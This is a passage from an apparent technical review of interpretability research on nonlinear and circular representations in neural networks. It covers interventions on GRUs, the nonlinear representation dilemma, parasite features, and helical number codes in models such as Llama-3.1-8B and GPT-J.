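On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, items that could combine several directions rebuilt the activations better than items limited to one, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual items agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders, while the subspaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. So even curved items are much less stable individually than the subspaces they span together. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, and Fel and colleagues steered with their blocks in an image generator, so neither group has yet used its design to change a variable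 inside a language model.

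## Small networks with nonlinear codes, and the limits of nonlinear intervention

The redesigned autoencoders work on circles because a circle lies in a flat subspace of its own. The onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks separates the positions of a sequence only by scale. No position has a subspace of its own, so a researcher needs a more flexible intervention. But a flexible enough intervention can produce the predicted answers even in a network that doesn't use the variable.

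### Two digits in one number

Suppose a network stores the digits 7 and 3 in a single number, 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.3. Anyone who knows the two scales can easily edit either digit. Adding 0.2 changes the second digit to 5, and subtracting 2 changes the first digit to 5. But no linear formula can read the second digit, just as no threshold could pick out the middle of three tokens in the earlier example. It can be read by rounding 7.3 down to 7, subtracting the 7 from 7.3 and multiplying by 10, but rounding isn't linear. Patching can't isolate either digit, because copying the number from another run replaces both.

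The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained are gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which update a single state vector at each token:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current token and the previous state, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, where 1 overwrites the coordinate and 0 leaves it unchanged.

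In a network with 64 hidden units, all the gates close in unison, a little more with each token. Suppose their values are 0.5 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.02 for the third. If we ignore the effect of the earlier state on $u_t$, the first token ends up with a scale of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.44, the second with 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 and the third with 0.02. Each scale is about a fifth of the one before. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates close sharply, and the gates for different coordinates close at different positions, so each position gets its own coordinates.

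The scales must shrink fast enough for the network to identify which token comes next. In a simplified model that Csordás and his co-authors built by hand, each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. The scales of all later tokens then sum to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 of the current token's scale, so the current token always dominates. With a ratio above 0.5, the later tokens of a long sequence could outweigh it.

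### Three hypotheses about the same networks

The network had to read one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. While repeating, it received each output as its next input. Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the network's state stores the sequence, each with its own intervention.

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested it with a version of distributed alignment search that learns both the rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to which position. For example, with base "x d y c" and source "b q a r", copying the contents of the subspaces for positions one and three from the source to the base should make the network output "b d a c".

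The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own last output as input could then find the pair that begins with that token and output the other member. It would need another mechanism to handle sequences with repeated tokens.

They arrived at the third hypothesis, the onion code, by looking at the gates of the smallest networks. Its intervention replaces one token with another at position $j$:

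$$h' = h + s_j \odot \left(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\right), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

The vectors $E$, one for each token, and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned by training the intervention with the network frozen. All nine positions use the same token vectors, and only the scale changes between positions.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
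|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network repeats the sequence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit: subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Edit: subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit: magnitude-based | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The zeros could mean that the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that received no feedback while repeating and so couldn't remove one token at a time. In these networks, the edit for pairs reached 0.95 at 64 units, so the search can find a linear code in 64 dimensions when there is one.

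The magnitude-based edit did not outperform the linear edit by having more parameters to fit. At 64 units, it has 30 × 64 parameters for the tokens and 4 × 64 for the scales, 2,176 in all. The linear edit's rotation has 2,016 free parameters in 64 dimensions, and the linear edit also learns how to divide up the coordinates. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, the magnitude-based edit fell to 21%.

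A general-purpose nonlinear probe does not find this code either. At 64 units, a linear probe that decoded the whole sequence at once had an accuracy of 1%, and a small general-purpose neural network reached 4%. A probe that identified the dominant token, subtracted it at its scale and repeated the process reached 97%. The onion code suits small networks because it needs only 30 directions, whereas storing each of 30 tokens at each of nine positions along its own direction would take 270.

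In the last column of the table, the magnitude-based edit works 94% of the time on the networks with 1,024 units, even though these networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the gates of the large networks, which also close in order, by giving each coordinate its own rate of decay. An edit can therefore succeed without matching the code that the network uses. The evidence for the onion code in the small networks is stronger because both linear edits fail there and the gates visibly close together.

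The onion code may also be rare. It suits tasks that use the tokens in order or in reverse, but it can't give access to an arbitrary position. Csordás and his co-authors suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test this.

Small transformers trained on modular addition had already shown that one code can serve two algorithms. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after division by 113. The network places the numbers on circles with several periods, combines the positions to get the angle for $a + b$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks with similar circles that instead average the two positions:

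$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},$$

and likewise for the sines. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle gives the sum, while its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. These networks compute with points inside the circle, where the weekday example had no day at all. Recording the number circle would not reveal which algorithm a network uses.

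### A proof that any algorithm fits any network

The magnitude-based edit has a fixed form with a few thousand numbers to fit. If a researcher allows any invertible function as the alignment map, the test loses all its force. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

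1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has a neuron to spare for each variable of the algorithm, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one further neuron in every layer.
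5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and his co-authors also prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely meets the second, if its activations are exact real numbers.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one layer and one variable. Each activation that an ordinary input produces gets a number $n$, and the alignment map sends that activation to the coordinates $(n, n)$. The first coordinate represents the variable and the second represents everything else. Either coordinate identifies the input, so a lookup table can read the variable's value from the first.

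If input 2 is the base and input 5 is the source, copying the first coordinate from source to base gives $(5, 2)$. No ordinary input has these coordinates, so the map can still translate them back into any unused activation. The pair also identifies both inputs, which determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. The map therefore translates $(5, 2)$ into an activation that makes the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are uncountably many of them and only countably many pairs to assign, so each pair can have its own and the map stays invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

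In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

For their nonlinear maps they used reversible residual networks, whose layers all have exact inverses, and they compared these with rotations.

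In the first task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two equalities are easier to change earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the equalities are easier to change. The most complex map also reached over 80% on an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

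For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector and uses it to compute the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map tested. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the necessary information but the map was too small to use it. A map can therefore exist in theory even when training fails to find it.

The second task used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text ends just before naming the person Kristi gives it to, so the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. On randomly initialised models of every size, the nonlinear maps reached 100%. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, which never learn the task. This goes beyond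 the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It's possible because the map determines the activation from which an intervened run continues, so it can supply an ability that the network lacks.

Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training, where it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect before training began and at every step after, so its score contains no information about what the model has learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly along with the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

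The simpler maps therefore detect something that training creates. The researchers lean toward concluding that the model has learned a linear code, but they can't justify this formally. In some cases even a rotation scored higher than the model, which suggests that the rotation too had learned part of the task.

### Testing a map on values it has not seen

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different lesson. In their view, even a contrived map gives real control, because whoever sets the variable gets the output that the algorithm predicts. Such a match need not explain much, however. A good explanation should also predict what a network will do on untried inputs or after further training, and there is no reason to expect that from a contrived map.

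Their point about control seems too generous for an untrained network, because there the map does nearly all the computation, and a separate program that computed the answers would give as much control. But their demand for generalisation suggests a practical test, and Sutter and colleagues had already run a version of it. Interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test prompts used different names from those used to fit the map.

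This result makes the perfect scores much weaker evidence, since they came from new prompts with familiar names. The choice of what to hold out therefore matters. A researcher could fit a map of the days of the week on five days and test it on the other two. Fitting it on all seven and testing it on new sentences about the same days would be a much weaker test.

The onion edit has passed only part of such a test. It works on new sequences, but each token's vector came from edits at all nine positions. Learning a token's vector from some positions and using it at the others would be more convincing. A magnitude code should allow this, because the token has the same direction at every position, whereas a lookup table would fail.

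### Restricting the map in advance

Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, avoids the theorem. Geiger and colleagues see some justification for this restriction, since a map that stays close to how the network itself works is more likely to generalise. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use.

Under a nonsense rule, "the man" takes the verb "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule. Suppose two of the model's coordinates are $(g, n)$. The coordinate $g$ is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later part of the model uses it. The coordinate $n$ is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and it controls the verb. The base "the man" is at $(-1, -0.5)$ and the source "the woman" is at $(1, -0.5)$.

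A rotation by 45 degrees creates a coordinate along the diagonal, $(g + n)/\sqrt2$. Copying its value from source to base adds $(1, 1)$ to the base, which moves it to $(0, 0.5)$. The second coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The intervention used a difference in gender to move the model along the number direction, although the two are not connected in the model's own computation. The researchers call a variable like this diagonal coordinate a parasite feature.

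They prove that an invertible linear map can do this if one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and each group of inputs is compact enough along the first direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too. In Pythia-1B, rotations had only a modest effect under the nonsense rule, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates worked well.

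The nonsense rule is harmless because nobody would propose it as an explanation, but the same kind of map also seemed to find a more plausible variable. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute whether the last digits produce a carry. If so, replacing that value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly richer linear map can produce this change, but rotations can't.

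Two further checks suggest that the map had not found a real carry variable. In the first, the researchers moved activations to points all over the map's two-dimensional plane. The prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but only movement along the other changed the answer by ten. When they did the same for subject-verb agreement, each group of prompts lay in the region that produced its own verb form. In the second check, they removed the carry plane from the model's activations. Addition accuracy went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the second check isn't conclusive alone. The model may also represent the carry in some nonlinear form that this map missed.

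Testing on held-out inputs does not expose a parasite feature, because the gender of a new noun separates the prompts just as well. The maps in these experiments did work on held-out prompts. It is more informative here to check whether ordinary inputs already lie where the intervention would put them.

### Comparison with untrained networks

*Parasite Features* concerns trained models, but many false findings also appear in the simpler case of untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a brain scanner and a standard analysis found "emotional" activity in a dead salmon. It reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT, a transformer that processes text. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

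The paper recommends repeating every analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For narrower questions, resetting a single block shows whether the finding depends on what that block has learned, and testing a partly trained model shows when in training the finding appears.

An alignment map's raw score is less informative than the margin by which its score on the trained network exceeds its score on an untrained one. In the largest Pythia model, this margin was about zero for an eight-layer map and large for a rotation. However, the comparison would probably miss parasite features, because a direction that controls a verb's number is itself a product of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations can still fit a trained network equally well.

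Perfect agreement under interventions can also leave a variable's location undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that an algorithm that matches a network also matches any invertible rewriting of that network. Agreement alone therefore can't establish which coordinates are the natural ones.

### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher who suspects a nonlinear code can't rely on rotations alone, since they would have missed the onion code. The alternative is to try maps of increasing complexity and report the accuracy of each. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. Proposed remedies included measuring how well the probe learns arbitrary labels and counting the bits needed to describe it, but none became standard. There is still no rule for how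 much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

Plotting the intervention's accuracy against the size of the map, for both the trained network and an untrained copy, would show much more than a single score. If the trained network reaches high accuracy with a small map and the untrained copy needs a large one, training has made the variable easier to manipulate. If the curves coincide, the intervention gives no evidence of a learned variable. Csordás and colleagues did not report this comparison for the onion edit. Their best evidence against a spurious fit is that they derived the form of the edit from the gates before training it, and that the edit failed when they removed the exponential scaling.

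Interventions on pretrained language models may not need an unrestricted map. Geiger and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one has shown a truly nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The known circles lie in flat subspaces, so a rotation can isolate the subspace, and a formula with a few parameters, such as an angle and a radius, can then describe the position along the curve. Such a formula leaves far less room for a lookup table than an eight-layer reversible network does.

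## Replacing circular and helical codes in pretrained language models

Engels and colleagues changed the weekday or month inside a language model by moving its activation to another point on the circle. Others have since made similar replacements for numbers and for the length of a line of text. The models' answers changed as predicted, so the models use the information on these curves. It is harder to show that a model also computes with a curve, for example by moving around the month circle to add months.

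### Overwriting the starting day

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and a similar template gave 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, even though it also represents weekdays and months as circles.

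The researchers first trained a circular probe on the activations at the starting day's token. Let $W$ be the matrix that reduces an activation $h$ to its five leading principal components. The probe is the matrix $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \left\lVert P W h_j - c(\alpha_j)\right\rVert^2, \qquad c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the number of the day in prompt $j$. To change the day to $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation with

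$$h^* = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\left(c(\alpha') - P W \bar h\right).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the prompts, and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, converts a position on the circle back into principal components. The probe places $h^*$ exactly at the new day, and the components of $h^*$ outside the circle's plane have their average values.

Engels and colleagues averaged out the other dimensions because these might also encode the old day, and later layers might use that copy. This concern is reasonable because word statistics predict smaller circles that the days go around two and three times a week. The averaging tests whether the main circle alone is sufficient, but does not show that the model normally relies on it more than on other copies of the day. It would also work poorly for steering a model on ordinary text, because it erases whatever else the activation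 holds.

They measured the effect with logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They averaged the difference between the logits of the original and new answers over 294 weekday replacements and 1,584 month replacements. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day.

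It also usually worked better than copying only the five leading principal components, but this comparison is not quite fair. The five components contain the circle, so copying them should transfer at least as much information about the new day. Unlike the circle intervention, however, this baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any trace of the old day.

The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Around these layers, attention heads copy the starting day to the last token, where the model produces its answer, so changing the day at its original position after that is too late to affect the answer.

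### Radius, angle and nearby layers

The same formula can put the activation anywhere in the plane. In layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii, from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded which day got the highest logit. The results suggested that Mistral determines the day from the angle.

The sweep does not show that Mistral adds days by rotating the point. Suppose later layers contain seven linear detectors, one for each day, that respond in proportion to the activation's projection onto that day's direction. Doubling the radius would double every response without changing which one is largest, so these detectors would also produce answers that depend only on the angle.

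In a second test, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe inside the weekday plane from the cluster of autoencoder atoms they had found in layer 8 of Mistral. In layer 8, this probe gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (a negative number means that the new answer has the higher logit). When they moved both probes to layer 6 without refitting them, the ordinary probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the probe in the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. The ordinary probe had probably fitted details specific to layer 8 and to these 49 prompts, whereas the autoencoder was trained on more than a billion tokens of varied text.

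### Numbers on a helix

A weekday has an obvious period of seven, but whole numbers have no natural period. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found periodic structure in the number representations of three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{100}\right],$$

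with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the residual stream. With a single period the shape would be an ordinary helix, and with four it is a helix whose circles share one straight axis.

For example, 37 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 2, 144 degrees on the circle with period 5, 252 degrees for period 10 and 133.2 degrees for period 100. Moving to 38 changes these angles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. The circle with the longest period gives the approximate size of the number, and those with shorter periods separate it clearly from its neighbours.

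Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out when they analysed GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers, but the period of 2 disappeared when they analysed 361. They chose a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Replacing activations with the fitted helix provides stronger evidence.

They gave the models all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J answered with 80.5% accuracy and Llama with 98.0%. For the patching, they paired each problem $a + b$ with a second problem $a' + b$. In the second problem, they replaced the activation at the token for $a'$ with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to the first problem. They compared the helix with the real activation for $a$, its nine leading principal components, the circles without the straight axis, and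 a polynomial of the same size. The table gives each method's best result in any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the best result with the real activation.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
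| $a$ modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation and clearly outperforms the principal components, which are computed from the real activation. The circles account for nearly all of the recovered effect, and adding the straight axis helps only slightly. The principal components do better for division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number representations must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

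Three controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%, the kind of test on unseen values that the very flexible alignment maps had failed. Removing the helix's few dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The helix is therefore close to both sufficient and necessary, which is more than Engels and colleagues showed for the weekday circle.

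Other researchers have found similar codes more widely. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained sinusoidal probes on six models from three families, using numbers in natural-language sentences, and the probes could decode numbers they had not seen. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether a model needs circular codes to learn addition from scratch depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If answers span several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which forces it to develop circular codes. If an answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circular codes appear varies with the optimizer.

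### Adding two positions on the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers with the "Clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks trained on modular addition. To add 37 and 25 on the circle with period 10, the model adds their angles, 252 and 180 degrees. The total is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, the position for numbers ending in 2. The same steps on the circle with period 100 give 133.2 + 90 = 223.2 degrees, the position of 62.

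A model cannot do this by adding the two vectors, because the sum of two points on a circle is generally not on the circle. It needs products, as in

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

The researchers traced how GPT-J likely computes $a + b$. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Judged by the effect on the answer, the nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ reproduced the last token's activation better in some layers than 27 principal components did. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the problems correctly. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted sums of cosines kept roughly three quarters of this performance.

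GPT-J's mistakes also fit a periodic code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too small by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too large by exactly 10. Problems that need a carry were not overrepresented among the answers that were 10 too small, which is evidence against failure to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the conversion from the helix to logits, where numbers that differ by 10 get similar support from the circles with shorter periods.

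They also have a plausible explanation for why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. They fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number representations ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding points on it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Small errors in position matter much more when neighbouring numbers are close together, as they are on the line.

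However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so the Clock algorithm remains a hypothesis about how the model combines the two helices. The helix for $a + b$ explained less of the last token's effect on the answer in Llama. They suspected that Llama's different kind of MLP allows other algorithms.

### Comparing two curves to end a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict line breaks as well as words, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

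Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages. A linear probe in an early layer still predicts the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a good linear fit does not imply that the averages lie on a straight line.

They tested this six-dimensional subspace in two ways. First, they set it to zero, which greatly increased the model's prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. Second, in the aluminum example, they changed the count to $c$ by replacing one average with another:

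$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for the count $c$. Applying this change at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, altered the model's prediction of a line break, even when the change was restricted to the six dimensions. Unlike the replacement that Engels and colleagues used, this one leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The added vector depends on the current count, so a researcher has to know the count first.

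To decide whether to break the line, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the previous line break. Attention heads do this. An attention head scores each earlier token by an inner product between a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one, and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. If the count $i$ and the width $w$ were at the angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_w$ on one circle, the score could be

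$$\cos(\theta_w - \theta_i - \delta).$$

A head that rotates one curve by a small angle $\delta$ gives its highest score shortly before the end of the line, for any line width. With $\delta = 0$, the score would peak when the line is already full.

If the character count and line width are both encoded along a single direction, their inner product is the product of the two numbers, which doesn't determine how many characters remain. For example, 45 characters on a 50-character line would score 2,250 with 5 characters remaining, and 25 characters on a 90-character line would get the same score with 65 remaining.

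Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts. One head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Late layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. In three dimensions, such a boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

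The evidence that these heads compute with the curve comes both from the effect of changing the count and from the model's weights, which rotate one curve onto the other with the right offset. The account also predicted a new kind of error. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum example drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones were mostly related to code.

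### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe the representation of the character count in two equivalent ways. The first uses ten features from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers. These features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, much as place cells respond to parts of a track. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The second description treats the count as a position along a single curve and the ten features as local pieces of that curve.

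The curve gives a simpler explanation of the attention heads, because one rotation replaces a large table of interactions between pairs of features. The researchers call the extra effort of working with the separate features a "complexity tax". However, they found the features before they found the curve. Their early attempts with one-dimensional probes and patching had failed, partly because they didn't know that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately.

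The crosscoder has ten million features, many more than the autoencoders that diluted curves in Llama. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve into similar ranges, though some features split further according to the line width. At least for this one variable, this is evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries keep adding features to common curves, which could have meant thousands of features for the character count in this crosscoder.

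### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates six months after August by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting the sum to a month. It does not rotate around the month circle, although that would make the arithmetic easy. If January is at 30 degrees and each month adds another 30, August is at 240. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February.

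The two routes give the same answer, but researchers can tell them apart by what the model represents before it answers. The numbers 14 and 2 are the same point on a circle of twelve months, but on a circle with period 10 they are at 144 and 72 degrees, respectively.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model does the addition. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month and the number of months separately, with interchange intervention accuracies of 93% and 98%. Just after this MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could change the resulting month instead. The same happened with weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock.

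They then patched activations between month questions and ordinary sums. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. Copying the subspace from a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the month question's sum. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they always produced different numbers in the addition prompt. If the model had already computed the month by moving around a circle of twelve, it would have lost this difference.

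Some of the model's wrong answers came after a correct addition. For month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), patching still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases. The model's accuracy also suggests that it adds instead of rotating around the circle, where passing December should make no difference. It correctly answered every month question with a sum of at most 12, but only 55% of those where the count passes December. Part of the drop may reflect larger numbers, however, since accuracy kept falling as the sums grew.

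### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of the total. They picked the neurons whose output overlapped most with the subspace for the sum, then removed either these neurons or all the others in that MLP.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
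| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

Without the 28 neurons, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of it must be able to do some of the computation.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to a plane in which the sum appears as an angle on a circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points roughly to 22. The circle with period 2 separates odd sums from even ones. Removing the two neurons in that group shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers on either side.

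These neurons may also supply the products that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Llama has gated MLPs, in which a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. If the vector $g$ responds to the starting hour and $u$ to the number of hours to add, the neuron multiplies the two. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the work in this way. In ordinary addition, both vectors respond to both numbers, so the picture there is less clear.

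### Steering the sum

To change the sum directly, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the sine and cosine of each period on ordinary addition, and used them on calendar questions. For a target sum $n'$ and a period $T$, the probes first give the current position $(\hat c, \hat s)$ and its radius $r$. The intervention then moves the activation in that plane to

$$\left(\alpha r \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \alpha r \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right).$$

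For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and setting it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across all prompts, the target answers became likely in each task, even though the probes' training data contained no calendar questions.

But the experiment needed $\alpha = 10$, which moves the activation to ten times its original distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues could keep the weekday circle at its normal radius because they averaged out the rest of the activation. Feucht and colleagues left the rest in place, and they suggest that changing these circles alone may not fully override what later layers compute. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January". The experiment shows that the direction of the change matters, but at this strength it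 is weak evidence that the sums the model computes affect its output only through these circles. Patching between tasks is better evidence because it inserts activations at their natural size.

The weekday results are also less consistent than those for months. Patching worked best when Monday was numbered 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this discrepancy. They stand by the finding that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays, but do not claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

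### Storing a variable and computing with it

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, because the two groups intervened on different variables at different places. The circle at the token "August" stores the starting month. Changing it before the model copies the month elsewhere would have much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, whatever method the model used to add.

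| Place in "six months after August" | What Llama-3.1-8B represents there | Form of the code |
|---|---|---|
| "August" token, up to about layer 17 | Starting month, 8 | Circle of twelve months |
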